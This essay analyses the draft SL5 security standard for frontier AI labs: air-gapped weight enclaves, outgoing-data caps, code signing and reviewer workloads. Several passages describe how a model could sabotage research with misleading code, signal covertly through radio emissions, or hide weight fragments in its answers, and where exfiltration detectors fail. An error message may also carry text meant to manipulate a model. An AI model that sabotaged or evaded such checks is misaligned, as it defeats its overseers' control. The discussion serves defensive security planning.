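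A useful trial would also test the measures separately. Some groups might lose only internet access, while others would also have to get code signed before running it near the weights. Otherwise a company could learn that isolation halves its output but not which rule to change. Real reviewers would also need to handle the import queue, because approving every request instantly would hide much of the slowdown.

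Agents make part of this much easier than it used to be. A company could give identical copies of an agent several hundred research tasks, randomly choose which copies can reach the internet, and compare their success rates and how much human help they need. It could do this on its existing network, well before building an isolated facility, by blocking outside connections for half the copies. The test would give a first estimate of *s* for agents, but it would not measure the effects on hiring or remote work.

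## How would an isolated research network divide up the work?

How much an isolated company's research would slow down depends on how much of its work falls under the strictest rules. The SL5 Standard applies those rules only to the machines that handle the weights of covered models. The rest of the company's research runs behind the same air gap but under looser rules, which is the standard's main concession to speed.

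### What the SL5 Standard is

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 under Lisa Thiergart, an AI security researcher, and Philip Reiner, who heads the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. They and four colleagues published version 0.1 of the SL5 standard in March 2026. About 100 specialists helped develop and test its requirements, in groups covering machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. The acknowledgements include Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. Being listed does not imply endorsement.

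This preliminary version covers only measures that a company has to start years in advance, such as secure buildings and new security features in chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the current path, companies will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

The standard is an overlay, a set of additions to NIST's catalogue of controls. NIST leaves blanks in many controls for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires organisations to remove "collaborative computing devices" from systems in secure areas, but leaves them to specify which systems and areas. Thiergart and colleagues fill in "all systems and devices" and name the areas, then add a paragraph of guidance that also rules out anything wireless. A company that already follows NIST's catalogue can quickly see what SL5 would change.

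The draft treats only about 40 controls this way. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), by comparison, lists 262 controls, adapted from the same NIST catalogue, that a company could put in place within six to 12 months. The SL5 list is shorter because it is unfinished. The complete version is to build on Impact Level 6, the US defence standard for cloud providers that handle secret information. A company that met every requirement in the draft would still have to build most of an ordinary high-security programme.

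The draft borrows NIST's numbering but is not a NIST standard. NIST is developing its own standards for AI data centres and held a workshop on them, *Securing AI Data Center*, in July 2026. Its agenda (NIST, 2026) puts Thiergart's talk on the overlay in the same session as talks on RAND's SL3 standard and on a framework from NIST's AI centre. The next version of the SL5 Standard is not out yet, but MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a project description from a research fellowship programme, lists it among the work that fellows could join. The team also plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with AI companies and to measure how productive researchers are behind an air gap, which could supply figures that nobody has yet.

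### The two layers

The outer layer, the air-gapped SL5 Network, can join several data centres and offices over encrypted links, provided that every site meets the same physical requirements. Whether such links can withstand a determined state is an open question. The offices matter because most AI researchers live in cities, while the largest data centres are often elsewhere. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that companies could not solve this by moving their engineers to the desert, because no engineers want to go. Under the draft, engineers could work in San Francisco on a protected network whose chips are hundreds of miles away.

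Nothing on the SL5 Network is open to the public, so a company could not serve customers from it. The company would need separate systems to serve them, and would have to decide which models it was willing to put on those systems.

The inner layer consists of one or more Weight Enclaves. They hold every system that needs direct access to a covered model's weights, which in practice means four kinds of work:

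- training the model
- fine-tuning it, which is further training for a narrower purpose
- inference, or running it
- mechanistic interpretability, which is studying its internal calculations to find out how it reaches those answers

Inference involves far more of the company than the other three do. When a researcher asks a covered model to summarise a document, her request uses the weights for a few seconds, but she never sees them. The document goes into the enclave, the model processes it there, and a summary comes out.

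The draft calls the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", using the term more loosely than elsewhere. Each enclave has a controlled connection to the rest of the SL5 Network, over which staff can send in new code and programs can send requests to the model. An intruder who has taken over an office computer therefore has a narrow route into the enclave. The cap on outgoing data is meant to stop the weights from leaving by that route.

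| Area | What it would hold | What code may run |
|---|---|---|
| Weight Enclaves | Covered weights and everything that works on them directly | Only code that the company has tested and signed; no interactive coding |
| Rest of the SL5 Network | Workstations, research software, less capable models | Approved software, under rules that each company sets to balance speed and security |
| Confined environments within the SL5 Network | Experiments, including those that models write and launch | Code that has not been through full human review, with limited privileges |

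If the enclave rules covered the whole network, the company would have to test and sign every program its agents wrote. Suppose the agents write 30,000 programs a day and one in 50 has to run next to the weights. Applying the rules only inside the enclave would cut the number of approvals to 600 a day. That is still a lot, but a company could plausibly hire enough reviewers or automate much of the work.

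The division also gives the strictest protection to the model weights, where it works best. Malicious code in a confined environment might spoil an experiment or read whatever research files it can reach, but to steal the weights it would have to break out, get into the enclave, pull terabytes through a narrow connection and then cross the air gap. The arrangement protects research ideas less, because people who work on the wider network will remember many of them when they go home.

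Few people and programs need access to the enclaves, but the enclaves may hold most of the company's chips if it trains its largest models there and runs them there for all its agents.

Each company also decides which models count as covered, and the draft sets no capability threshold. A company in a hurry would have a reason to designate as few as possible, because researchers working on a model outside the enclaves would avoid the signing rules and the cap. But a capable model left outside would have only the wider network's protections against theft. If a company designated too many models, even routine small experiments might have to run in an enclave.

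The benefits would be uneven. Someone who tests training methods on small models could work much as before, but without an internet connection. An interpretability researcher studying the company's largest model would lose far more, because much of her work involves noticing something odd inside the model and immediately writing a few lines of code to examine it. She would have to get her tools approved beforehand and hope that they covered whatever she found. Companies rely on some research of this kind to judge whether a model is safe.

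### One experiment, crossing by crossing

The earlier example of reordering a model's training data shows how the layers would work together. This time a covered model proposes the experiment. Thiergart and colleagues spread the relevant rules over several controls, and combining them gives roughly this sequence:

1. A researcher in a secure office asks the model how the next version could become better at mathematics. Her request crosses into the enclave.
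2. The model suggests a new order for the training data and writes code for 200 small training runs. Software in the enclave removes the model's intermediate reasoning to save capacity, and the plan and code cross out.
3. The code starts in a confined environment, on chips outside the enclave. If it needs a package that the company does not have, the package must cross the air gap from the outside world and pass screening first.
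4. The code fails. The error message crosses into the enclave, and a corrected script crosses out. This happens 30 times.
5. The small runs finish. Their scores cross in, the model compares them, and its recommendation crosses out.
6. The researcher accepts the recommendation. Staff test and sign the change to the main training code, which then crosses into the enclave.
7. The chips in the enclave check the signature and start training the next covered model. Progress logs cross out, and the new weights stay inside.

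Data crosses the enclave boundary 66 times in this example, counting the logs as one transfer. Only the crossing in step 6 carries code that will run next to the weights, so only that one has to wait for a signature. The other 65 could each take a fraction of a second if the connection had enough capacity.

Debugging accounts for 60 of the 66 crossings. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the covered model could send out just a high-level plan and leave a less capable model on the wider network to carry it out. That model would write the scripts and fix the errors without involving the enclave, which would leave six crossings. Having the less capable model do the programming might be fine for a routine experiment but not for one that depends on difficult code.

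The results returned in steps 4 and 5 are a weak point because they come from unreviewed code and go straight to the company's most capable model. An error message could contain text written to manipulate that model. The draft's rule on staging areas covers only data from outside the company, but its broader rule on screening whatever a model reads seems to include error messages. If so, the imperfect detectors that screen imports would also have to check every error message.

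The company would also have to divide its chips. A connected laboratory can use idle training chips for small experiments overnight. Chips in an enclave run only signed code, so they could sit idle while experiments queued for the chips outside. Reassigning chips would mean physically moving them or redrawing the enclave's boundary, and neither is practical to do every evening.

Some kinds of training fit the design badly. Companies often improve a model's programming skills by having it write programs, running them and rewarding it for the ones that work. This changes the model's weights, so the training has to happen in the enclave. But the programs are new and unsigned, so they would apparently have to run outside, with the results sent back in. A single training run might involve millions of programs, which could strain the boundary more than research agents do. Thiergart and colleagues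 do not work through this case.

### Working in a shielded room

Every computer with access to the SL5 Network would be in what the draft calls a Red Zone, a room or building built to meet part of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's standard for places that handle its most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that muffles speech and blocks radio signals. There are no windows except where a safety code requires them, and those can't open. Filters on the electricity supply stop a spy from working out what the computers are doing by measuring the power they draw.

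A researcher would leave her phone and wireless headphones outside, then pass through two interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Her keyboard, mouse and network connection would all be wired. She could type messages to a colleague in another of the company's secure offices but could not call him, even over the company's own encrypted link, because the ban on microphones and cameras applies at both ends. To have a call, they would both have to go to a Black Zone, an area with no connection to the protected network. A Black Zone can be in the same building, so the walk might take only a couple of minutes, but the time would add up for people who make it ten times a day.

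At least two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, which makes it harder for a single bribed employee to tamper with equipment. An engineer who gets a call at 3 a.m. about a failing training run cannot fix it from home, and cannot go in without waking a colleague unless the company keeps a night shift.

The rule on who may enter could be even harder to work under. Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five sensitivity levels, from level 1 for ordinary corporate access to level 5 for the custodians of the weights. Only level 5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including level 4 staff, needs a level 5 employee to accompany them continuously while the company logs what they do. Since every workstation on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, a researcher who never touches the weights would need either level 5 clearance or an escort for the whole working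 day.

A company with 500 researchers could put nearly all of them through the most demanding checks, but this would be slow and would make the top level much less exclusive. It could instead keep level 5 small and use its most trusted people as escorts. The draft doesn't limit how many visitors one escort may watch, so a few might be able to supervise a large open office, though that would hardly be the close supervision that "escort" suggests. A later version could solve much of the problem by setting a lower level for offices than for the rooms with the weights, as the network itself is already divided.

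### Vetting without the government

Everyone at the company, down to level 1, would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. For levels 4 and 5, investigators would also interview the employee and people who know them. The company would repeat its checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

The restrictions on employees' private lives grow with each level. At level 3, employees have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At level 4, they also have to tell the company when they travel. Level 5 adds restrictions on what they may do after leaving the company and intensive monitoring of how they use the most sensitive systems. Researchers in this field often move between rival companies, so the restrictions on later work could put off some of the best candidates.

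Government clearances would be more thorough, but Thiergart argued in her talk that they take too long for the AI industry. By her informal estimate, an extremely high proportion of the industry's technical staff are also not US citizens, and companies could not replace them. She also opposed dividing information so finely that people know little beyond their own task, as secret government programmes often do, because she thought it would reduce productivity too much. An AI company that followed this advice would keep the free exchange of ideas that research depends on, but each employee could leak more information.

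Private vetting may not be enough, because a company can't search intelligence files for a candidate's links to a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues accept that companies may need help from the government, through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. They also leave open how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether the monitoring they want is feasible under privacy laws in Illinois and in California, where many AI researchers work.

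The building rules are also unsettled. A company that worries only about theft of weights and encryption keys could adopt fewer of ICD 705's requirements than one that also wants to protect its ideas or prevent sabotage, but the draft doesn't specify which requirements each would need. Luis Cosio, one of the draft's authors, presented an adaptation called AI705 at NIST's July workshop. The company's own security chief would certify that the rooms meet the requirements, and the task force lists as an open question whether this gives outsiders any real assurance.

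### The model as an insider

These checks apply to people, although in the experiment above the covered model wrote nearly all the code. Version 0.1 leaves measures aimed specifically at untrustworthy models to later versions. In her talk, Thiergart had listed containing and monitoring such models among the unsolved problems. She did not think anyone could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but argued that strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.

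A model that tried to escape would face the same barriers as a human thief, and it couldn't run its own program in the enclave without a signature. The guidance on shielding also covers a model that sends covert messages by varying its hardware's radio emissions. Racks that process covered models must therefore weaken such signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power.

Sabotage would be easier for the model because it would not have to breach any barrier. A model could propose a plausible experiment and write code that makes a bad method look good. The code would run in a confined environment, where the rules permit unreviewed code, and the misleading result would reach the researcher as ordinary text. The remaining safeguard would be the review of training code in step 6, but reviewers could approve a change that contains no malicious code and still makes the next model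 worse.

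## Can a cap on outgoing data protect the weights without stopping research?

The connection between a Weight Enclave and the rest of the SL5 Network has to carry everything the company's agents need from its best model, but be too slow to carry the model's weights. A hardware cap on outgoing data can meet both requirements if the agents need little output compared with the size of the weights. A company with tens of thousands of agents would probably have to keep most of its model's output inside the enclave.

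### Size divided by rate

The protection comes from a simple division:

time to steal the weights = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

Sending one terabyte takes 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second and about 3.2 years at 10 kilobytes per second. Both figures assume that the thief can use the whole connection and that nobody notices. The theft would take longer if the thief had to share the connection with the company's normal traffic.

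Thiergart and colleagues put the cap in their version of NIST's control SC-7(10), which requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and to test regularly whether they can. NIST mostly suggests ways to detect theft, such as looking for unusual traffic or hidden messages. The Thiergart draft keeps these methods as a supplement to the physical limit.

The limit is easier to trust than a monitoring program, which has to identify suspicious traffic. The device that enforces the limit only has to count bytes, so it can be a very basic machine with no operating system for an intruder to take over. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) proposed such limits for the data centres that run models. The idea was already familiar to specialists, but he worked out many of the details.

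How much a cap must slow a theft depends on how long the model stays valuable and whether anyone is likely to notice it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes three cases. A very fast leak ends before anyone can respond. A leak that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to stop it. If a leak takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth having by the time the leak is complete.

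A company aiming for SL5 has to plan for the slowest case, because it assumes the thief may go unnoticed. To make the theft of one terabyte take two years, it would have to set the cap at about 16 kilobytes per second. That is close to RAND's limit of 50 gigabytes a month, at which a terabyte would take 20 months. Thiergart and colleagues leave the figure to each company.

The calculation should use the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, which may be smaller than the company's own files because the weights can be compressed. Some capable models are also small to begin with. Both weaken the cap, so a company should leave a wide margin.

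### What 30,000 agents would need

Suppose 30,000 agents use a covered model, roughly the number at work on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. If each receives 50 tokens a second at 4 bytes a token, together they need 6 megabytes of outgoing data per second. A cap that allowed this would also let a thief take a terabyte of weights in 1.9 days.

Now suppose software inside the enclave drops the 90 percent of tokens that are intermediate reasoning and compresses the rest to a quarter of their size before transfer. The agents then need 0.15 megabytes per second, and stealing the weights at that rate takes 77 days.

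| Cap on outgoing data | Share for each of 30,000 agents | Time to steal 1 TB | Time to steal 10 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 MB/s | 200 bytes per second | 1.9 days | 19 days |
| 1 MB/s | 33 bytes per second | 11.6 days | 116 days |
| 0.15 MB/s | 5 bytes per second | 77 days | 2.1 years |
| 10 kB/s | 1 byte every 3 seconds | 3.2 years | 32 years |

The company has cut its outgoing traffic by a factor of 40, but a thief could still steal a one-terabyte model in about three months without exceeding the cap. Protecting that model for two years would require cutting traffic roughly tenfold again. The current cap would already protect a ten-terabyte model for about that long.

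Thiergart and colleagues anticipate this problem. Their cap relies on covered models being "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and they require other controls where this isn't the case. They don't say over what period to compare the two, and the choice of period makes a large difference. Even the reduced stream adds up to 4.7 terabytes in a year, nearly five times the size of the smaller model and about half the size of the larger one. On a yearly comparison, the company in the example would fail the condition with the smaller model and arguably with the larger one.

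A cap protects the weights less as a company automates more of its research. Twice as many agents need to send out twice as much data, and if the cap is doubled to allow this, stealing the weights takes half as long, because they stay the same size. A cap that suits a company today may be far too tight a year later, and the company will then be under pressure to loosen it.

The 6 megabytes per second in the example is closer to a peak than an average, because agents spend much of their time waiting for people or for experiments to finish. The company could set the cap nearer the average and let messages queue at busy moments. A delay of a few seconds would hardly matter to an agent about to start a two-hour training run, but it would matter more to one that needs 30 short replies in a row to fix a small error.

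It also leaves out packet headers, the addressing and control information that takes up at least 40 bytes of a standard internet packet, as much space as ten uncompressed tokens. A stream of short replies could therefore use more capacity on headers than on content. Greenblatt suggests combining a few tokens for each of about 100 requests in every message, and writing a new network protocol to keep the headers short. The device enforcing the cap would still have to count the headers, since a thief could hide data in them.

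Because the SL5 Network is air-gapped, weights that leak through the cap only reach another protected network. A company could therefore accept a somewhat looser cap on its enclaves than if they connected directly to the internet. Greenblatt considered a similar arrangement for staff who need a lot of model output. They could work in an adjacent data centre with its own upload limit, where a leak would do less harm than one to the open internet. A looser cap would make the company depend more on its guards and on the honesty of its staff, because a terabyte fits on a memory card.

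### Sending out less, and what research loses

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save capacity. All of them take something away from the researchers.

A company can move the systems that need the most data into the enclave. For interpretability research, there may be no alternative. A model with 100 layers, each passing on 10,000 two-byte numbers, would produce 2 megabytes of internal data for every token it reads. Exporting that data for a single 1,000-token document would use the entire cap of 0.15 megabytes per second for nearly four hours. The analysis therefore has to run next to the model, under the enclave's signing rules, and researchers wait for approvals instead of data transfers. Each tool the company moves inside also adds software to an enclave that is meant to contain as little as possible.

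Leaving out the model's reasoning probably reduces outgoing data the most, because current models often write far more while working out an answer than in the answer itself. An agent outside the enclave can run a command without knowing why the model chose it. But a person investigating why the agent spent all night on a useless experiment would want to read the reasoning, and so would anyone checking for sabotage. The company could store the full text inside the enclave, have an automated monitor read it there, and send out only the passages that the monitor flags or a person requests. People could then investigate particular cases, but they would rarely come across a problem by chance.

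The company can also summarise results before they leave. If a model answers 10,000 test questions at 500 tokens each, the answers come to 20 megabytes and the final score to a few bytes. Sending all the answers would occupy the reduced connection for just over two minutes, so the company could do this occasionally but not for hundreds of experiments a day. The score alone can mislead, however, because a model may get the right answers by exploiting a flaw in the test, which a researcher would discover only by reading the answers. A random sample of 100 answers would take little more than a second to send and would reveal any common fault, but it would probably miss the rare faults that safety tests are sometimes meant to find.

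The largest reduction in outgoing data comes from sending out only a plan and having a weaker model carry it out. How much of the stronger model's ability gets through depends on how much it can send. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme version. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempted a problem and then asked ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. Claude Opus, a much stronger model, answered them, and Haiku revised its work. Only the answers had to be transmitted, at one bit each. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had first got wrong, Haiku now solved 23 to 72 percent in the easier sets and 7 to 38 percent in the harder ones.

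Much of that improvement came from Haiku going over its own work again, not from Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it still recovered 19 to 67 percent on the easier sets and 6.5 to 36 percent on the harder ones. On two of the eight sets, this helped slightly more than ten bits from Opus did.

A research plan can contain far more information than that, about 16,000 bits before compression if it is 500 tokens long. Still, the experiment suggests that very brief guidance is least useful on hard problems, the ones a company would most want its best model to work on. The test problems were also short questions with checkable answers. A research experiment that runs for days gives a weaker model many more chances to misunderstand the plan.

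Compression hinders research less. According to Rinberg and colleagues, the common program gzip reduces most text to about a third of its size, and a language model can reduce suitable text to about a tenth. The sender and receiver run the same model, which predicts each next token, and the sender transmits only the information needed to correct the predictions. If the strong model first shortens its answer as much as it can, the result can be about 3 percent of the original size.

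The fourfold compression in the example is therefore modest. Tenfold compression would raise the theft time from 77 days to about 193, and compression to 3 percent would raise it to about 21 months. But a brief rewrite works better for an explanation than for a computer program, where a missing character can matter. The model that unpacks the text also has to run outside the enclave, so it must be one the company could accept losing. That model and the copy inside would each need their own chips.

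### From a proposal to Anthropic's controls

Greenblatt was mainly concerned with a company serving customers. Its models can produce an enormous amount of text, but he argued that the amount might still be manageable. A company that expected its best model to write vastly more text than it was trained on would usually do better to spend more on training a better model. Under a common rule of thumb for efficient training, a model has about one weight for every 20 training tokens. A top model's total output should therefore not be enormously larger than its weights.

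He imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that wrote a short book for every person on Earth, or about 800 trillion tokens in total. If the company could compress the text to a tenth of a bit per token, it would take up only 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

A tenth of a bit per token is optimistic. Fabien Roger tested compression for the proposal on small open models and got below one bit per token, but his results suggested that reaching a tenth would take further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the model. The calculation also depends on the model being very large. Greenblatt later said the idea looked somewhat less compelling because companies had begun to favour smaller models that use more computation on each answer. He added that customers don't usually need to receive the reasoning, which partly offsets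 this change.

He gave about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force a thief to break into the building, and about a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. He says he is not a security expert, and no expert had reviewed the proposal, so these are informed guesses.

Anthropic was using a version of the idea a year later. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. (AI Safety Level 3 is a tier in Anthropic's policy, separate from RAND's SL3.) They were among more than 100 new security controls, and Anthropic singled them out as more experimental than the rest. The report does not give the maximum rate at which data may leave.

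To restrict its outgoing data, Anthropic first had to find out what was leaving, where it was going and why. The company reports that this work improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions, even before the limits were tight. Any company planning a Weight Enclave would need the same inventory, and could start it on a connected network years before it had a secure building.

Anthropic's controls rely on detection much more than the SL5 cap does. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that unusual use of the connection raises an alarm, and the security systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would find it very hard to take the weights before being detected. This approach suits the attackers Anthropic said it aimed to stop at this level, who include criminal groups and corporate spies but not states that specifically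 target the company. Against a state that can evade detection for years, the limit would have to be low enough to protect the weights even if the theft went undetected. Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to move its weights to air-gapped networks and described the controls as a step towards that.

### Checking outputs for hidden weights

A cap limits all outgoing data because any byte could be part of a theft. If the company could show that most of the data contained no part of the weights, it could let more through. But an intruder who controls the machine running the model could hide fragments of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. The answers would still make sense, so a human reader or a simple filter might not notice.

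In their 2025 work on verification, Rinberg and colleagues proposed to catch this by running the model again:

1. A trusted system records each request, the answer, and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices the model makes when picking its words.
2. A separate, trusted machine selects some of the records at random and processes them with a clean copy of the model.
3. It compares the words that the model should have chosen with the words that were sent, and reports suspicious differences to the security team.

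Given the same request and seed, the two machines should produce almost identical output. Small differences remain because chips can add up the same numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently. In these experiments, more than one token was possible at only about 2 percent of positions. An intruder who wants to stay unnoticed has to hide data within these differences, and so can hide very little.

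The researchers calculated that less than 0.5 percent of the output's capacity remained available for hidden data on one open model with 30 billion weights, which slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take over 200 days instead of about one. Checking also takes less computation than generating, because the second machine can process a finished answer all at once instead of word by word, and it needs to check only a sample.

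If the same factor applied to the 30,000 agents, smuggling out a terabyte of weights through their full output of 6 megabytes per second would take more than a year, compared with 1.9 days without verification. The company would then be able to let people read the model's reasoning again and still be better protected than with the reduced stream and no verification.

That would be a very good trade-off for research, but it depends on several strong assumptions. The intruder must have no other way to send data, be unable to alter the records, and not know which answers will be checked. The checking machine must be uncompromised, and it would have to be in a Weight Enclave because it needs the weights. If the same attacker had tampered with chips in both machines, their agreement would prove little. The factor of 200 is also a statistical result for one model, whereas a hardware cap limits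 outgoing data whatever the software does.

The check covers only text that the model generates. Training logs, charts and interpretability results also leave the enclave, and to verify them in the same way, a company would have to rerun the programs that made them. The check would also miss a model that was itself trying to send out a secret, because the clean copy would choose the same words and the two outputs would match.

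More recent tests show how hard it is to turn the method into a usable alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) applied the 2025 detector to four open models and raised an alarm at the first word the detector classed as dangerous. This gave false alarms on nearly all innocent traffic, which would soon lead a security team to stop investigating them, and missed one kind of attack altogether. The test is a little harsh, since the 2025 paper deliberately left each company to decide how to combine the evidence from many words.

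Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues proposed an alarm that adds up weak evidence over many answers. It can run indefinitely while keeping the chance of ever giving a false alarm below a chosen level. In their tests it gave no false alarms and caught the less careful attacks quickly, but it missed some slow leaks. They conclude that verification can reduce this kind of leak but not eliminate it, because a model in use has to send out answers.

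The company also has to calibrate the new alarm to the differences that are normal for a particular model, its software and the kind of requests it receives. If any of these changes, the company may have to recalibrate it. A company serving a finished product might recalibrate every few months, but an AI laboratory might change its model or software every week and give its agents different work every day, so the alarm would often be out of date. The laboratory could keep the low cap during each recalibration and raise it afterwards, but the agents' capacity would then rise and fall with the software schedule.

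For the next few years, the hard cap will probably have to provide most of the protection, with verification further slowing any theft that stays below the cap. A company with very large weights could still give its agents a reasonable data allowance. One whose best model is only a terabyte would have to either accept that the weights could be stolen in weeks or severely ration what its agents receive.

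Neither measure protects short secrets, such as research ideas or the encryption key to a backup of the weights. Even at 10 kilobytes per second, a key of a few dozen bytes could leave in under a hundredth of a second. Thiergart and colleagues want the enclave's chips to hold their keys in dedicated storage that the surrounding computers cannot read.

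## How can machine-written code be approved fast enough to run next to the weights?

A tight cap on outgoing data pushes work into the Weight Enclave, where a company has to approve every program before it runs. The company could probably keep up if only a small share of its agents' code had to run there and most experiments only required new settings for programs it had already approved. Research that needs to run new code next to the newest model would still be slow.

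### What has to happen before code runs in an enclave

CM-7(5) is the source of the rule that an enclave runs only tested and signed code, with no interactive coding. Thiergart and colleagues' guidance on SI-7(15) extends the signature check to the accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of an AI model's calculations. It covers even "operator binaries", the small compiled programs that carry out single steps such as multiplying two tables of numbers.

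The draft refers to SA-11 for the tests themselves, but the guidance it adds there is about hardware, such as detecting counterfeit parts. NIST's underlying text suggests manual code review, automated analysis and simulated attacks, and leaves the depth to each organisation. A company would therefore have to write its own test standard, and could start from NIST's list of minimum tests for software developers. The list includes automated analysis of the source code, a search for passwords left in it, and fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to see whether it breaks. Machines can run all of these quickly, but the tests are better at finding accidental flaws than malicious code written to pass them.

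The draft is also unclear about whether a person has to read the code. The rule for enclaves mentions only testing and signing. But when Thiergart and colleagues describe the looser rules outside enclaves, they refer to code that has not passed "the full human review process", which implies that enclave code has. If software could approve changes, the bottleneck would be far smaller than if a person had to approve each one.

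In practice, approval and signing would go roughly like this:

1. An agent or engineer submits a change, and automated tests run on it.
2. Reviewers read the change and approve it.
3. A build machine turns the source code into a binary, the form that computers run.
4. A signing machine computes the binary's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key.
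5. The enclave's computers and chips recompute the hash, check the signature and refuse the file if anything differs.

The last two steps take a fraction of a second. The delay comes from the reading and from having to repeat it. Microsoft's *Use code signing for added control and protection*, which covers a similar system for Windows, warns that any change to a file may invalidate its signature. An agent that corrects one character therefore has to go through all five steps again.

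A signature shows that somebody with the key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the approval was wise. Anyone who gains control of the signing machine can approve whatever they like, so a company would want more than one person to authorise its use. Thiergart and colleagues require two people for sensitive actions, and each company makes its own list of these. If the action is an operation on the weights, at least one of the two must be a level 5 custodian. If a company listed releasing code into an enclave as a sensitive action, every change to that code would need two approvals.

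### What the exception for experiments leaves out

Unreviewed code may run in confined environments outside the enclaves, so nobody has to review the many experiments that fail. But those environments cannot hold covered weights, so this exception doesn't cover research on the newest model. Suppose an agent wants to fine-tune that model with a new formula for scoring its mistakes. The formula may take only ten lines of code, but those lines determine how the weights change and have to run beside them. The agent can catch most programming errors by testing the code on a small model outside, but this won't show how the large model responds, which is the purpose of the experiment.

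Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers. The company could grade the model's answers in a confined environment outside the enclave, but the answers would first have to cross the boundary. A million answers of 500 tokens each come to 2 gigabytes, which would take nearly four hours to send over the earlier example's connection of 0.15 megabytes per second. A company that trained this way every day would soon want the grading program inside the enclave, where each new version would need a signature.

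Interpretability researchers have even fewer ways around the rule, but they could at least build and test their tools on a less capable model before submitting them for approval.

No company has published how much of its research needs the newest model's weights. The share is probably highest just after a company finishes training a new model, when its researchers have the most reason to study and improve it. The approval queue would also be longest then.

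### How many reviewers the enclaves would need

Suppose 30,000 agents each make five code changes a day, for a total of 150,000. A person who reviews 20 changes in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. The table shows how many reviewers the company would need at that pace and at a slower pace of about an hour and a half per change.

| Share of changes that must enter an enclave | Changes to review each day | Reviewers at 20 a day | Reviewers at 5 a day |
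|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150,000 | 7,500 | 30,000 |
| 10% | 15,000 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 75 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 150 | 8 | 30 |

No AI company could find 7,500 qualified reviewers, let alone screen them for a state's spies. Finding 75 is feasible, but agents run seven days a week, so 75 reviewers would have to be on duty every day. With five-day work weeks, that requires at least 105 employees, or 210 if every change needed two approvals.

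Exactly 75 reviewers for 1,500 changes would have no slack, so a busy day or a few sick colleagues would create a backlog that the team could never clear. If everyone worked office hours, a change submitted in the evening would wait until morning. Agents could do other work in the meantime, but each experiment would still advance by only one or two steps a day.

Evidence from ordinary software companies suggests that people under this kind of pressure review less carefully. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He chose as his measure the number of pull requests each engineer completed. (A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can check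 before it joins the shared code.)

The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They estimated AI's effect by comparing each developer's output before and after first using the tools, relative to colleagues whose use had not changed in the same months. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Their more cautious estimate, which excludes anything that affected the whole company in a given month, is that AI increased output 1.46-fold.

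The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

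Those reviewers had other jobs, so a person could do more than three reviews a month, but the figure still suggests that 20 careful reviews a day is optimistic. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to completion than the same developers' other work of similar size. Reviewers did not ask for more rounds of changes on them, although *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8 percent more rounds.

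The quality of the company's software did not visibly suffer. Developers reversed changes no more often than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick bug fix. He and colleagues call these coarse measures that miss many defects, and they studied only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools. The measures would be even less useful for detecting an attack, because developers reverse a change after noticing that something has broken, and a competent spy would write code that works perfectly while secretly doing something else.

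Review is often even less thorough in open-source projects. In popular ones, 61 percent of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026). Agents alone reviewed 59 percent of the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. But *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when people take part, they often guide the agent instead of inspecting its code independently. Reviewers in an enclave would have to avoid the same habit every day while impatient colleagues wait for approval.

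### Sorting changes by risk, and letting models review them

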